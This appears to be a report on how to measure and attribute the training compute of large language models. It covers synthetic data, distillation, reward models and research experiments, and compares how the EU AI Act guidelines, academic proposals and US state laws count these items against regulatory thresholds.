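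Some of the work that models do on training data is hard to classify as generation. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers give the example of Kimi K2, for which models produced whole practice environments, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. Other models rate the quality of existing text or expand a simple mathematics problem into individual reasoning steps. Even a small model can use a lot of compute if it reads enough text. A filter with 1 billion parameters that read 100 trillion tokens of web pages would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the example model's pre-training compute.

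#### Filtering and the cost of a sample

It would be convenient to give each synthetic token a standard cost and multiply by the size of the dataset. Filtering makes this impossible. Developers often use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and only the best go into the dataset. Erben and colleagues describe one developer keeping the best of 10 answers and another keeping the top 1 per cent of 100. The cost depends on the share kept:

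generation FLOP per kept token = 2G / s

G is the number of parameters in the generator, and s is the share of its tokens that the developer keeps. For a generator with 100 billion parameters and answers of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives:

| Share kept | FLOP per kept token | FLOP per kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2G | 2 × 10^14 |
| 1 in 10 | 20G | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1 in 100 | 200G | 2 × 10^16 |

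Training on a token takes 6N FLOPs. If the generator is as large as the main model, generating the data therefore takes more compute than training on it when the developer keeps less than a third of the output. The grader adds more compute because it has to process the rejected answers too. Every figure in the table would double if the grader were as large as the generator, or if half the generator's tokens were reasoning that the developer then removed.

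Two identical answers in a finished dataset may have taken amounts of compute that differ a hundredfold, and a reader can't tell this from the text. If a developer who kept one answer in 10 tightens the filter to one in 100 after generation has finished, the compute per remaining answer rises tenfold. Preference training also needs bad answers to pair with good ones, so a sample rejected from one dataset could be essential to another.

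A correct figure for generation therefore requires a log of every token that the generator processed. The developer would still have to decide how to divide that compute between the models that train on the data. If five models train on the example dataset, assigning 6 × 10^23 FLOP to each would count the same compute five times. Dividing by five would give each model 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but that figure would fall each time the developer trained another model on the data.

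### The case of UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public set of graded answers for preference training, and the developers of Tülu 3 adapted its method for their own data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset's production in unusual detail, but doesn't give enough information to calculate the full compute used.

The researchers took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, write an answer, for a total of 255,864 answers. GPT-4 then scored every answer on the same four qualities as in Tülu 3 and wrote a critique of it. The instructions averaged 185 tokens, the answers 305 and the critiques 143.

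Only three of the 17 models that generated UltraFeedback's answers were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. The other 14 were open, although Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback as an example of untraceable compute because many of the models were closed. Most of the open models have their size in their name, so the compute they used is easy to estimate. Thirteen of them have 380 billion parameters in total. If each generated a seventeenth of the answers, together they used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 10 per cent utilisation could perform in less than a day.

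GPT-4 did all the grading, so closed models matter more than their number suggests. It graded the four answers to each instruction together. If it scored the four qualities in separate passes, it processed at least 520 million tokens for the scores and critiques, four times as many as all 17 models processed to write the answers. That minimum excludes the grading guidelines and GPT-4's explanations of its scores. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but the grading would have taken about 10^20 FLOP with 100 billion active parameters and about 10^21 FLOP with a trillion.

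Both figures are tiny next to the compute used to train a large model. The bigger gap is the compute used to train the 17 models, which outsiders can only guess at for the three commercial ones. Adding up the figures for the rest would overstate the total, because ten of the open models belong to Meta's LLaMA series or derive from it, and several of those share the same pre-training.

Some of the instructions also depended on compute spent on earlier models. About 20,000 came from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two datasets that those models had largely written. The models' own training data may have included text from still earlier models.

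UltraFeedback has a paper that lists its sources, but most datasets contain some synthetic text that nobody labelled. Erben and colleagues point out how difficult it is to find such text, let alone identify the model that wrote it. Denain and Wu mention a test by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 on Claude's answers, or the model may have learned the name from AI-written web pages. Denain and Wu treat the test as very weak evidence for deliberate copying.

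### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from one correct token at a time. In distillation, a student model, usually a small one, learns from a larger teacher's scores for every possible next token. These scores, called logits, convert into probabilities, which contain more information than the correct token alone. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the training text supplies only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 6 per cent and an unrelated word almost nothing, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. Training reduces the error

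error = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The error is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student can therefore learn distinctions that the teacher needed much more training to acquire.

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers identify three sources of compute here too: the student's training, the teacher's training and the calculation of the teacher's logits. For a student with S parameters and a teacher with T, training the student and calculating the logits take

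C = D × (6S + 2T)

If the teacher is more than three times as large as the student, its forward passes take more compute than training the student. With a teacher of 1 trillion parameters, distilling the example model on all 15 trillion tokens would take 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train the student and 3.0 × 10^25 to compute the teacher's logits. These figures exclude the compute needed to train the teacher.

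Even the compute for the logits can be hard to assign to one model. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth, and "codistilled" one of them, Maverick, meaning that teacher and student trained together. A teacher in training already needs a forward pass on each token, so a student training on the same tokens can use the resulting logits with almost no extra compute. The 2T in the formula could then count as part of the teacher's training, the student's or both.

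#### Why nobody can assign the student a share

The training compute attributed to DistilBERT, an early distilled model, depends heavily on whether its teacher, BERT, is counted. According to Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. If BERT's training compute is 100, DistilBERT's is 3 without the teacher and 103 with it. Both totals are misleading, since 3 units could not produce such a model from nothing and a total of 103 makes a small copy look like a bigger project than the original.

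A figure in between would need a rule for dividing the teacher's compute. Dividing it equally among students has the same problem as dividing the compute spent on a dataset, since each new student would lower the figure for existing ones. It would also treat a student that learned from a few million of the teacher's tokens like one that learned from trillions. Dividing it in proportion to the tokens each student learned from would fix this second problem, but tokens differ in value. A teacher's help on a difficult proof may improve the student more than a million tokens of small talk.

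Erben and colleagues see two obstacles to dividing the compute according to the improvement in the student, although this method sounds fairer. First, it is very hard to measure how much the compute spent on an auxiliary model improves the data it produces. Second, even if a developer could show that a teacher had raised the student's test scores by a certain amount, the developer would have no reliable way to convert that gain into a number of operations.

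The closest thing to a conversion is the "compute-equivalent gain" that Davidson and colleagues used to compare ways of improving finished models. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a student with a teacher did as well as one trained on its own with five times the compute, the gain would be five. To measure this, the developer would need to train more models without the teacher, perhaps using more compute than the original run. The gain would also vary from test to test. Most importantly, it would measure the compute the student's developer saved, which may be far more or far less than the teacher's developer used.

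#### Learning from a competitor's answers

Many people also use "distillation" to mean training on a teacher's written answers, without its logits. These answers are a form of synthetic data, and they can be collected through ordinary paid access to someone else's model. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is 13 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in the example model's instruction tuning.

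When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, its records don't include the compute used to write them, because the teacher runs on other companies' chips. The teacher's developer has records of that compute but sees only a customer asking questions and may not know that the answers will train another model, so neither developer can give a complete figure alone.

### Reward models

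The compute totals in the previous sections include running a reward model but not training one. Training one takes compute to generate sample answers and to learn from comparisons between them.

Generating answers and training a reward model on them take little compute when the answers are short. Suppose the example model generates 10 million answers that average 1,000 tokens including the request, and the developer trains a reward model of the same size on them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP and training the reward model takes 6 × 10^21. The total of 8 × 10^21 is 0.09 per cent of pre-training compute, slightly more than instruction tuning takes.

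The compute that a reward model adds to the total depends on where the reward model comes from. If it starts as a copy of the main model, its pre-training is already in the main model's total. Cui and colleagues instead built their reward model, UltraRM, on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They trained one version on UltraFeedback's 340,025 answer pairs alone. A single pass over those pairs would take about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 6,000 times as much. Without that pre-training, UltraRM couldn't have judged answers well. Its best version agreed with human preferences 71 per cent of the time on average across four sets of test comparisons.

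A reward model's score carries less information than a teacher's logits, but the quality of the scores largely determines how well reinforcement learning works. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers report that OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI has published no compute figure for the verifier. A verifier that must follow long proofs may need its own reasoning RL. If that training were as long as the example model's, it would add another 10^24 FLOP.

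Reward models raise the same attribution problem as distillation. A developer can use one reward model to train several main models, and can improve it over the years between them. A more accurate reward model leads to a better main model, but there is no accepted method for using that improvement to decide what share of the reward model's compute to attribute to the main model.

### Experiments and models that nobody released

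Before a final training run, developers test new designs on small models, compare mixes of data and do practice runs at increasing scale. They also finish some models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) compares the cost of all this work with the cost of the final runs.

Their calculation divides the cost of the final runs by all spending on compute for research and development (R&D). The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu list the models each company released over a similar period, starting one quarter later to allow for the delay between training and release. They estimate each model's FLOP, convert it into chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, and multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00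 an hour. Because most inputs are uncertain, they repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. This is a lower bound because the calculation removes the models' final runs but not the research that led to them.

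The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because they come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI combined $3 billion for "training" with an estimated $2 billion for "research", because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The biggest final run was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of these ranges cost about $130 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour, and the high ends cost about $1.2 billion at $3. Even the high figure is 24 per cent of the $5 billion total, so the finding doesn't depend on a precise estimate for this model.

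These are shares of money, and final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Denain and Wu explain that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs account for 10 per cent of spending and achieve 30 per cent utilisation, while everything else achieves 10 per cent utilisation. Final runs would then perform 25 per cent of the FLOP. At that ratio, the example model would require about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of research in addition to its roughly 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and post-training. If utilisation were equal, the research would require about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

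The remaining compute includes synthetic data generation and auxiliary model training as well as experiments, so adding a separate estimate for the first two to the R&D total would count them twice. Olmo 3's ratio of about two chip-hours of experiments to each chip-hour of final pre-training is a better guide to experiments alone. By that ratio, too, the final run used a minority of the compute.

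Anthropic's finances suggest that the pattern continued into 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D, which puts R&D compute at $4.45 billion or more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Even if a run of that size cost $200 million, nearly three times Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, Anthropic would need more than 11 such runs in six months to use half of the R&D compute. This is only a rough check, since the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

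Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of the company's R&D compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories describe who did the work and for what purpose, but they don't separate final runs from experiments, so they can't replace Denain and Wu's estimates.

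#### What published ideas cost to develop

Company accounts show total research spending without breaking it down by idea. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Where the original paper on an improvement gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute of every model the researchers had trained for it.

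| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most language models | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training over many chips | Negligible |
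| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 |

These six together used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of the example model's pre-training compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could verify them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO's developers used hardware with a top speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about that of 50 H100s, but only for short tests.

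Research takes most of the compute budget, yet Barnett's estimates of the compute needed to develop each idea are small, largely because they count only the experiments in the paper that introduced it. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the idea built on, and later tests of whether it still helped in much larger models. Barnett therefore calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. A company also has to test how dozens of such ideas work together at its own scale. The study covers only pre-training methods in open models, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to develop reasoning RL or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

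It wouldn't make sense to add a share of this research to each model's total, because almost every large language model since 2017 has used the Transformer, and dividing 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP among them would give each a negligible amount. A company that follows others can also benefit from compute-intensive experiments without repeating them, so Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

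New ideas are also taking more compute to develop. Barnett finds that the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continues, a typical innovation will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028, as much as the example model's entire reasoning RL.

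## What laws and standards count, compared on one model

The example model's training compute ranges from 9.00 × 10^24 to 1.96 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on which operations count. The EU threshold of 10^25 lies inside that range. The totals below add up figures from the previous sections for pre-training on 15 trillion tokens, one instruction-tuning run, DPO on a million pairs and reasoning RL on 10^12 generated tokens. They also include the 3 trillion tokens of unpublished data that another model wrote, of which the developer kept a tenth.

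| Added to the total | FLOP | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.00 × 10^24 | 9.00 × 10^24 |
| Parameter updates in all later stages | 6.07 × 10^23 | 9.61 × 10^24 |
| Writing rollouts and running the reference model | 4.00 × 10^23 | 1.0007 × 10^25 |
| Writing the private synthetic data, including discarded text | 6.00 × 10^23 | 1.061 × 10^25 |
| Training the model that wrote that data | 9.00 × 10^24 | 1.96 × 10^25 |

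Rollouts and reference passes take the total past 10^25 FLOP by only 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This excess equals the compute used for instruction tuning and DPO together, or about half an hour on the developer's 10,000 H100s. The total is this close to the threshold because the example uses round numbers, but any provider near a threshold has to know which of these rows belong in its total.

### How the EU counts

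The 10^25 threshold comes from Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but the article doesn't explain what this includes. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the count to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

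The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will enforce these obligations according to its own reading.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. A provider uses the cumulative total to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For every other purpose, such as the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, it counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The example model's cumulative total is 1.061 × 10^25. Its narrower figure is 9.61 × 10^24, or 1.0007 × 10^25 if generating rollouts contributes "directly" to the updates that use them, which the Commission doesn't clarify. Either value is far above 10^23, but the difference could matter to a company that modifies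 the model, because its duties depend on whether it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

As a general rule, providers should count toward the cumulative total all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission applies this rule to synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. For the example model, the full 6 × 10^23 FLOP counts. A provider also has to count the compute used to train any existing parameters that it merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

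The Commission lets providers leave out six kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training the parent models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value models
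- recomputing activations to save memory

This exemption covers the training of teachers and auxiliary models but not their use. Running them contributes to the main model's capabilities, so it falls under the general rule. The reference passes therefore belong in the example model's EU total, although the annex doesn't mention reference models.

The same distinction has large effects in distillation. The forward passes of the trillion-parameter teacher from the previous section would bring the example model's total to at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, while the teacher's own training would add nothing. If the teacher and student trained together, as Meta's Behemoth and Maverick did, the provider could argue that the forward passes were part of the teacher's training and leave them out too.

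In PPO, the exemption covers only part of the value model's compute. The forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and produces the estimates that the main model learns from. The backward pass takes 4N and only trains the value model, so leaving it out reduces PPO's total from 18N to 14N. A provider that treated all 6N as training an auxiliary model would report 12N.

### Whether a distilled model inherits its parent's compute

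Some legal summaries give a different rule for distillation. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which presents the law firm DLA Piper's reading, the compute of a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must include the FLOP used to create the original model. A quantised version stores each parameter in fewer bits.

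The annex directly contradicts this for distillation, since it exempts the training of parent models. Suppose another company uses the example model as the teacher to train a student with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP and running the teacher takes 2 × 10^23, for a cumulative total of 2.6 × 10^23. If the teacher's training compute also counted, the student's total would be more than 10^25 and the law would presume that it poses systemic risk.

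The summary may reflect a separate part of the guidelines, on a model's lifecycle. In that part, the European Commission treats whatever a provider develops from its own large pre-training run as the same model, and says that distillation, quantisation and merging make models hard to tell apart. A provider that distils or quantises its own model therefore still has the duties that apply to the original. DLA Piper's conclusion often holds in these cases, but this is because the small version is legally part of the larger model, not because anyone adds the parent's FLOP to the student's.

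It is unclear whether the teacher's training compute counts when a developer makes a student by removing some of the teacher's layers and training the rest on the teacher's logits. That compute produced parameters the student reuses, which would normally make it count, but compute used to train a distillation parent is exempt. Counting it is the better reading, because the annex requires providers to include any compute that contributed directly to updating the model's parameters. The same requirement must limit the Commission's remark that the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, that remark would let a provider leave out a model's own pre-training if the model learned from an earlier version of itself.

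### Versions of the EU text

The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. But the European Commission was still offering the July 2025 documents on its page in August 2026. The update describes the same 10^23 criterion as the July 2025 text, so its dates are probably wrong.

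In July 2026, the EU adopted a regulation amending the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes Mayer Brown lists concern high-risk systems, the labelling of AI-generated content, small companies and a ban on apps that create fake nude images. None of these changes affects the compute threshold.

Older commentary can also mislead because it may describe the draft guidelines. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April by the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement body, set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 and presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick, records that the final version raised the threshold to 10^23, set an error margin of 30 per cent and added a list of activities that providers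 can leave out.

One useful provision disappeared between the versions. The AI Office had recognised that a provider who obtains synthetic data from a third party may not know how many samples the seller rejected, and it would have allowed a documented, reasonable estimate. The final annex has no special rule for this situation. Suppose the example model's developer had bought its 300 billion synthetic tokens privately:

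| Share of output that the seller kept | Compute for writing the data | Example model's total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 × 10^22 | 1.007 × 10^25 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.061 × 10^25 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.60 × 10^25 |

A buyer who can't tell these cases apart can't be sure that an estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The annex requires only the provider's "best judgement", which probably allows a guess if the provider documents it.

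### Gaps in the rule on synthetic data

Publishing a dataset can lower the compute that officially counts toward a model's total. The European Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. That reasoning fits text a developer finds on the web, but the exemption as written also covers data the developer generated and then released. If the example model's developer published its 300 billion synthetic tokens, the model's total could fall from 1.061 × 10^25 to 1.0007 × 10^25. With slightly less reasoning RL, publishing them would bring the total below the threshold. The annex doesn't specify when the data has to become public, or whether the 2.7 trillion rejected tokens would still count if the developer published only the rest.

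The boundary between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is also unclear. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't if the developer throws away the results. Suppose the 3 trillion tokens came from ten batches, each made with a different method, and the developer used all of one batch and discarded the rest. The nine discarded batches would add 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP if treated as rejected samples, but nothing if treated as failed experiments. The more alike the batches are, the harder it is to call nine of them experiments, but the annex gives no test for telling the two apart.

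The largest item in doubt is the 9.00 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model that generated the data. The general rule could include this compute, since a better-trained generator produces better data. But the annex mentions only the forward passes used to generate the data, and it exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as reward and value models. A data generator plays a similar role, and if the main model imitates its answers, the generator also resembles a distillation parent. The most plausible EU total for the example model therefore excludes the generator's training and is 1.061 × 10^25 FLOP.

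### Counting what shapes the parameters

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed counting computation that updates the parameters or produces training inputs specific to the model. They also proposed averaging the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates, and exempting activities from detailed tracking if together they take less than 20 per cent of the total. The Commission adopted only part of this proposal.

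Without the exemption, the example model's total is 1.0007 × 10^25. Rollouts and reference passes count because they depend on the state of the model in training. The synthetic data doesn't count, since other developers could train on it too. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation. They defend the exclusion partly because synthetic text is hard to detect, and partly because they want the rules to treat companies that generate such data the same as those that obtain it elsewhere.

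The Commission's version follows the recital more closely but makes a different distinction, between public and private data. Whether a dataset is public is easier to check than whether another developer could have used it. But this distinction is a weaker guide to what made a model capable, because a model learns the same amount from a text whether or not it is public.

The two approaches also differ on auxiliary models that learn alongside the main one. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models if each depends on the other's current state. PPO's value model seems to meet this condition, since it learns from the main model's latest answers and the main model's next update depends on its estimates. PPO's count would then be the full 18N per token, compared with the Commission's 12N or 14N.

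The study averages the two estimates inconsistently, using the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex with the proposed guidance. The harmonic mean is always lower unless the estimates are equal. If the architecture-based estimate were 9.00 × 10^24 and the hardware-based estimate 1.112 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.95 × 10^24. The Commission avoided the issue by letting providers choose a single method.

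Erben and colleagues built on a 2024 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading AI developers. They agree with much of its technical advice but consider it an incomplete account of "cumulative" compute. For the example model, a count limited to end-to-end training of the final model gives 9.61 × 10^24 FLOP if it covers only parameter updates, and 1.0007 × 10^25 FLOP if it also covers generating and scoring rollouts. A company following such a standard could therefore place the same model above or below the EU threshold.

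### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the broadest proposal in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The first of their seven principles is to count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, even if it wasn't strictly necessary or was far removed from the last training run. Their main concern is what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a powerful teacher model, uses it to train a student with little compute, and reports only the student's compute. They find that the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations leave this loophole open. The Commission's final guidelines also leave it open because they exempt the training of teachers. Casper and colleagues had only the Commission's draft to compare with their principles, and they read it as counting teacher models.

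If the example model's developer also trained the generator, this principle gives at least 1.96 × 10^25 FLOP. Recomputed activations also count because the chips perform that work, and they could add 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplications by zero count for the same reason, although Erben and colleagues leave out parameters set to zero. Discarded training runs count as well. If final runs perform a quarter of a company's research and development FLOP, as in the previous section, including all research would bring the total to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues, however, treat basic research as a grey area that developers should explain in an itemised report.

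Casper and colleagues' example of the loophole is weaker than their argument. They point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, yet its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training, so the project looked far cheaper than it was. By DeepSeek's later figures, the whole R1 project would add only about 5 per cent to V3's chip-hours. The loophole leaves out a much larger share of the compute when the teacher is much larger than the student or took much longer to train.

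Under the principles, developers can leave out the compute behind open resources that they obtained free of charge, partly because records of how others made them are often poor. If the example model's generator were another company's open model, the compute used to train it would be excluded. The total would return to 1.061 × 10^25, which still includes the compute the developer used to run the generator. To stop developers from releasing half-finished models just to exclude them, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

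Developers could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting this work would give a provider near a threshold a reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training often improves a model's abilities too, and the two effects are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require an auditable justification for each exemption. The European Commission exempts safety testing as diagnostic work, but not safety training. An exemption would hardly change the example model's total, since all of its instruction tuning and DPO took less than 0.1 per cent of it.

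| Item | European Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing rollouts | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Yes |
| Running a reference model | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if reusable | Yes |
| Public synthetic data | No | No, if reusable | No, unless the developer recently released it |
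| Training a distillation teacher | No | No, if frozen | Yes, unless it is an open model |
| Training a reward model | No | No, if frozen | Yes, unless it is an open model |
| Discarded training runs | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluations | No | No | Yes, unless only for safety |

The Commission's count and the one that Casper and colleagues propose each include training that the other leaves out. If a developer starts from another company's open model, the Commission includes that model's training, but Casper and colleagues don't. Casper and colleagues do include the training of a closed teacher that the developer trained itself, which the Commission leaves out.

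### American laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, teachers or auxiliary models. Generating rollouts is an essential part of reinforcement learning, so the natural total for the example model is 1.0007 × 10^25 operations. A developer that counted only parameter updates would get 9.61 × 10^24.

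Both figures are about a tenth of the California threshold, so the ambiguity has no effect on this model. A model with ten times as much compute at every stage would be just above the threshold with rollouts and reference passes included (1.0007 × 10^26) and below it without them (9.61 × 10^25). California also counts integer operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point ones. A developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic would have to count that part in California but could argue for leaving it out in the EU.

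New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations but required that the compute cost more than $100 million. A separate route covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Because this route depends on the student's origin, no one has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it along the lines of California's law. The act doesn't cover the example model by either route, because neither the model nor its generator comes near 10^26 operations.

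New York's original text required developers to meet both a cost condition and a compute condition before the rules applied. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds, either of which would be enough to trigger the rules. A developer that buys human-written data can have high costs and low compute, and one that relies on synthetic data can have the opposite. Requiring both conditions would let either kind of developer avoid the rules.

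Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, introduced the American figure of 10^26 but didn't specify which stages or auxiliary work to count.

### One model, several totals

| Rule | Example model's total | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, cumulative | 1.061 × 10^25 | 1.0007 × 10^25 if the synthetic data is public |
| European Commission, parameter updates | 9.61 × 10^24 | 1.0007 × 10^25 if rollouts contribute "directly" |
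| Erben and colleagues | 1.0007 × 10^25 | 9.00 × 10^24 with the 20 per cent exemption |
| End-to-end training only | 9.61 × 10^24 | 1.0007 × 10^25 if rollouts are part of the run |
| Casper and colleagues | At least 1.96 × 10^25 | 1.061 × 10^25 or more if the generator is another company's open model |
| California's SB 53 | 1.0007 × 10^25 | 9.61 × 10^24 if only updates count |

None of these rules gives the pre-training figure of 9.00 × 10^24 without an exemption, although that figure is the easiest for an outsider to calculate.

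#### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a reported 9.00 × 10^24, the true value could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The first four totals for the example model are within that range, and they differ by at most 1.61 × 10^24, or 18 per cent of the lowest. Only the total that includes the generator's training, 1.96 × 10^25, is outside it.

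A regulator who saw only the final number therefore couldn't tell whether the provider had left out the synthetic data, the rollouts or everything after pre-training. An ordinary error in the pre-training estimate could hide the same omissions. For a model of width 10,000 trained on 8,000-token texts, leaving out attention lowers the estimate by about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as leaving out all the synthetic data.

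The margin allows for uncertainty about a total that should already include every item the annex requires, so providers can't use it to leave these things out. If the developer's best judgement is 1.061 × 10^25, it can't report 9.00 × 10^24 on the grounds that the lower figure is within 30 per cent. The provider also has to document its assumptions and uncertainties, which would reveal a missing stage more clearly than the total does.

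The annex is less helpful to a provider whose estimate is close to the threshold. For any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, the permitted error is large enough that the true figure could be on the other side of 10^25. The Commission doesn't explain whether such a provider should rely on its central estimate or on the upper end of its error range.

#### The 20 per cent exemption

The exemption that Erben and colleagues propose would let providers actually leave some activities out. They set the limit at 20 per cent by rounding up from about 18 per cent, the typical error that remains after averaging the two estimates. They argue that smaller omissions can't be distinguished from this error, and that thresholds operate on a scale of tenfold differences anyway. A provider would certify that its unreported activities together stayed below the limit, though the regulator could still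 ask for details.

By their own definition, everything after the example model's pre-training comes to 1.007 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10 per cent of the total. The developer could leave out instruction tuning, DPO and reasoning RL together and report 9.00 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though the full count is above it. Adding the synthetic data would raise the omitted share to 15 per cent, which the exemption would also cover.

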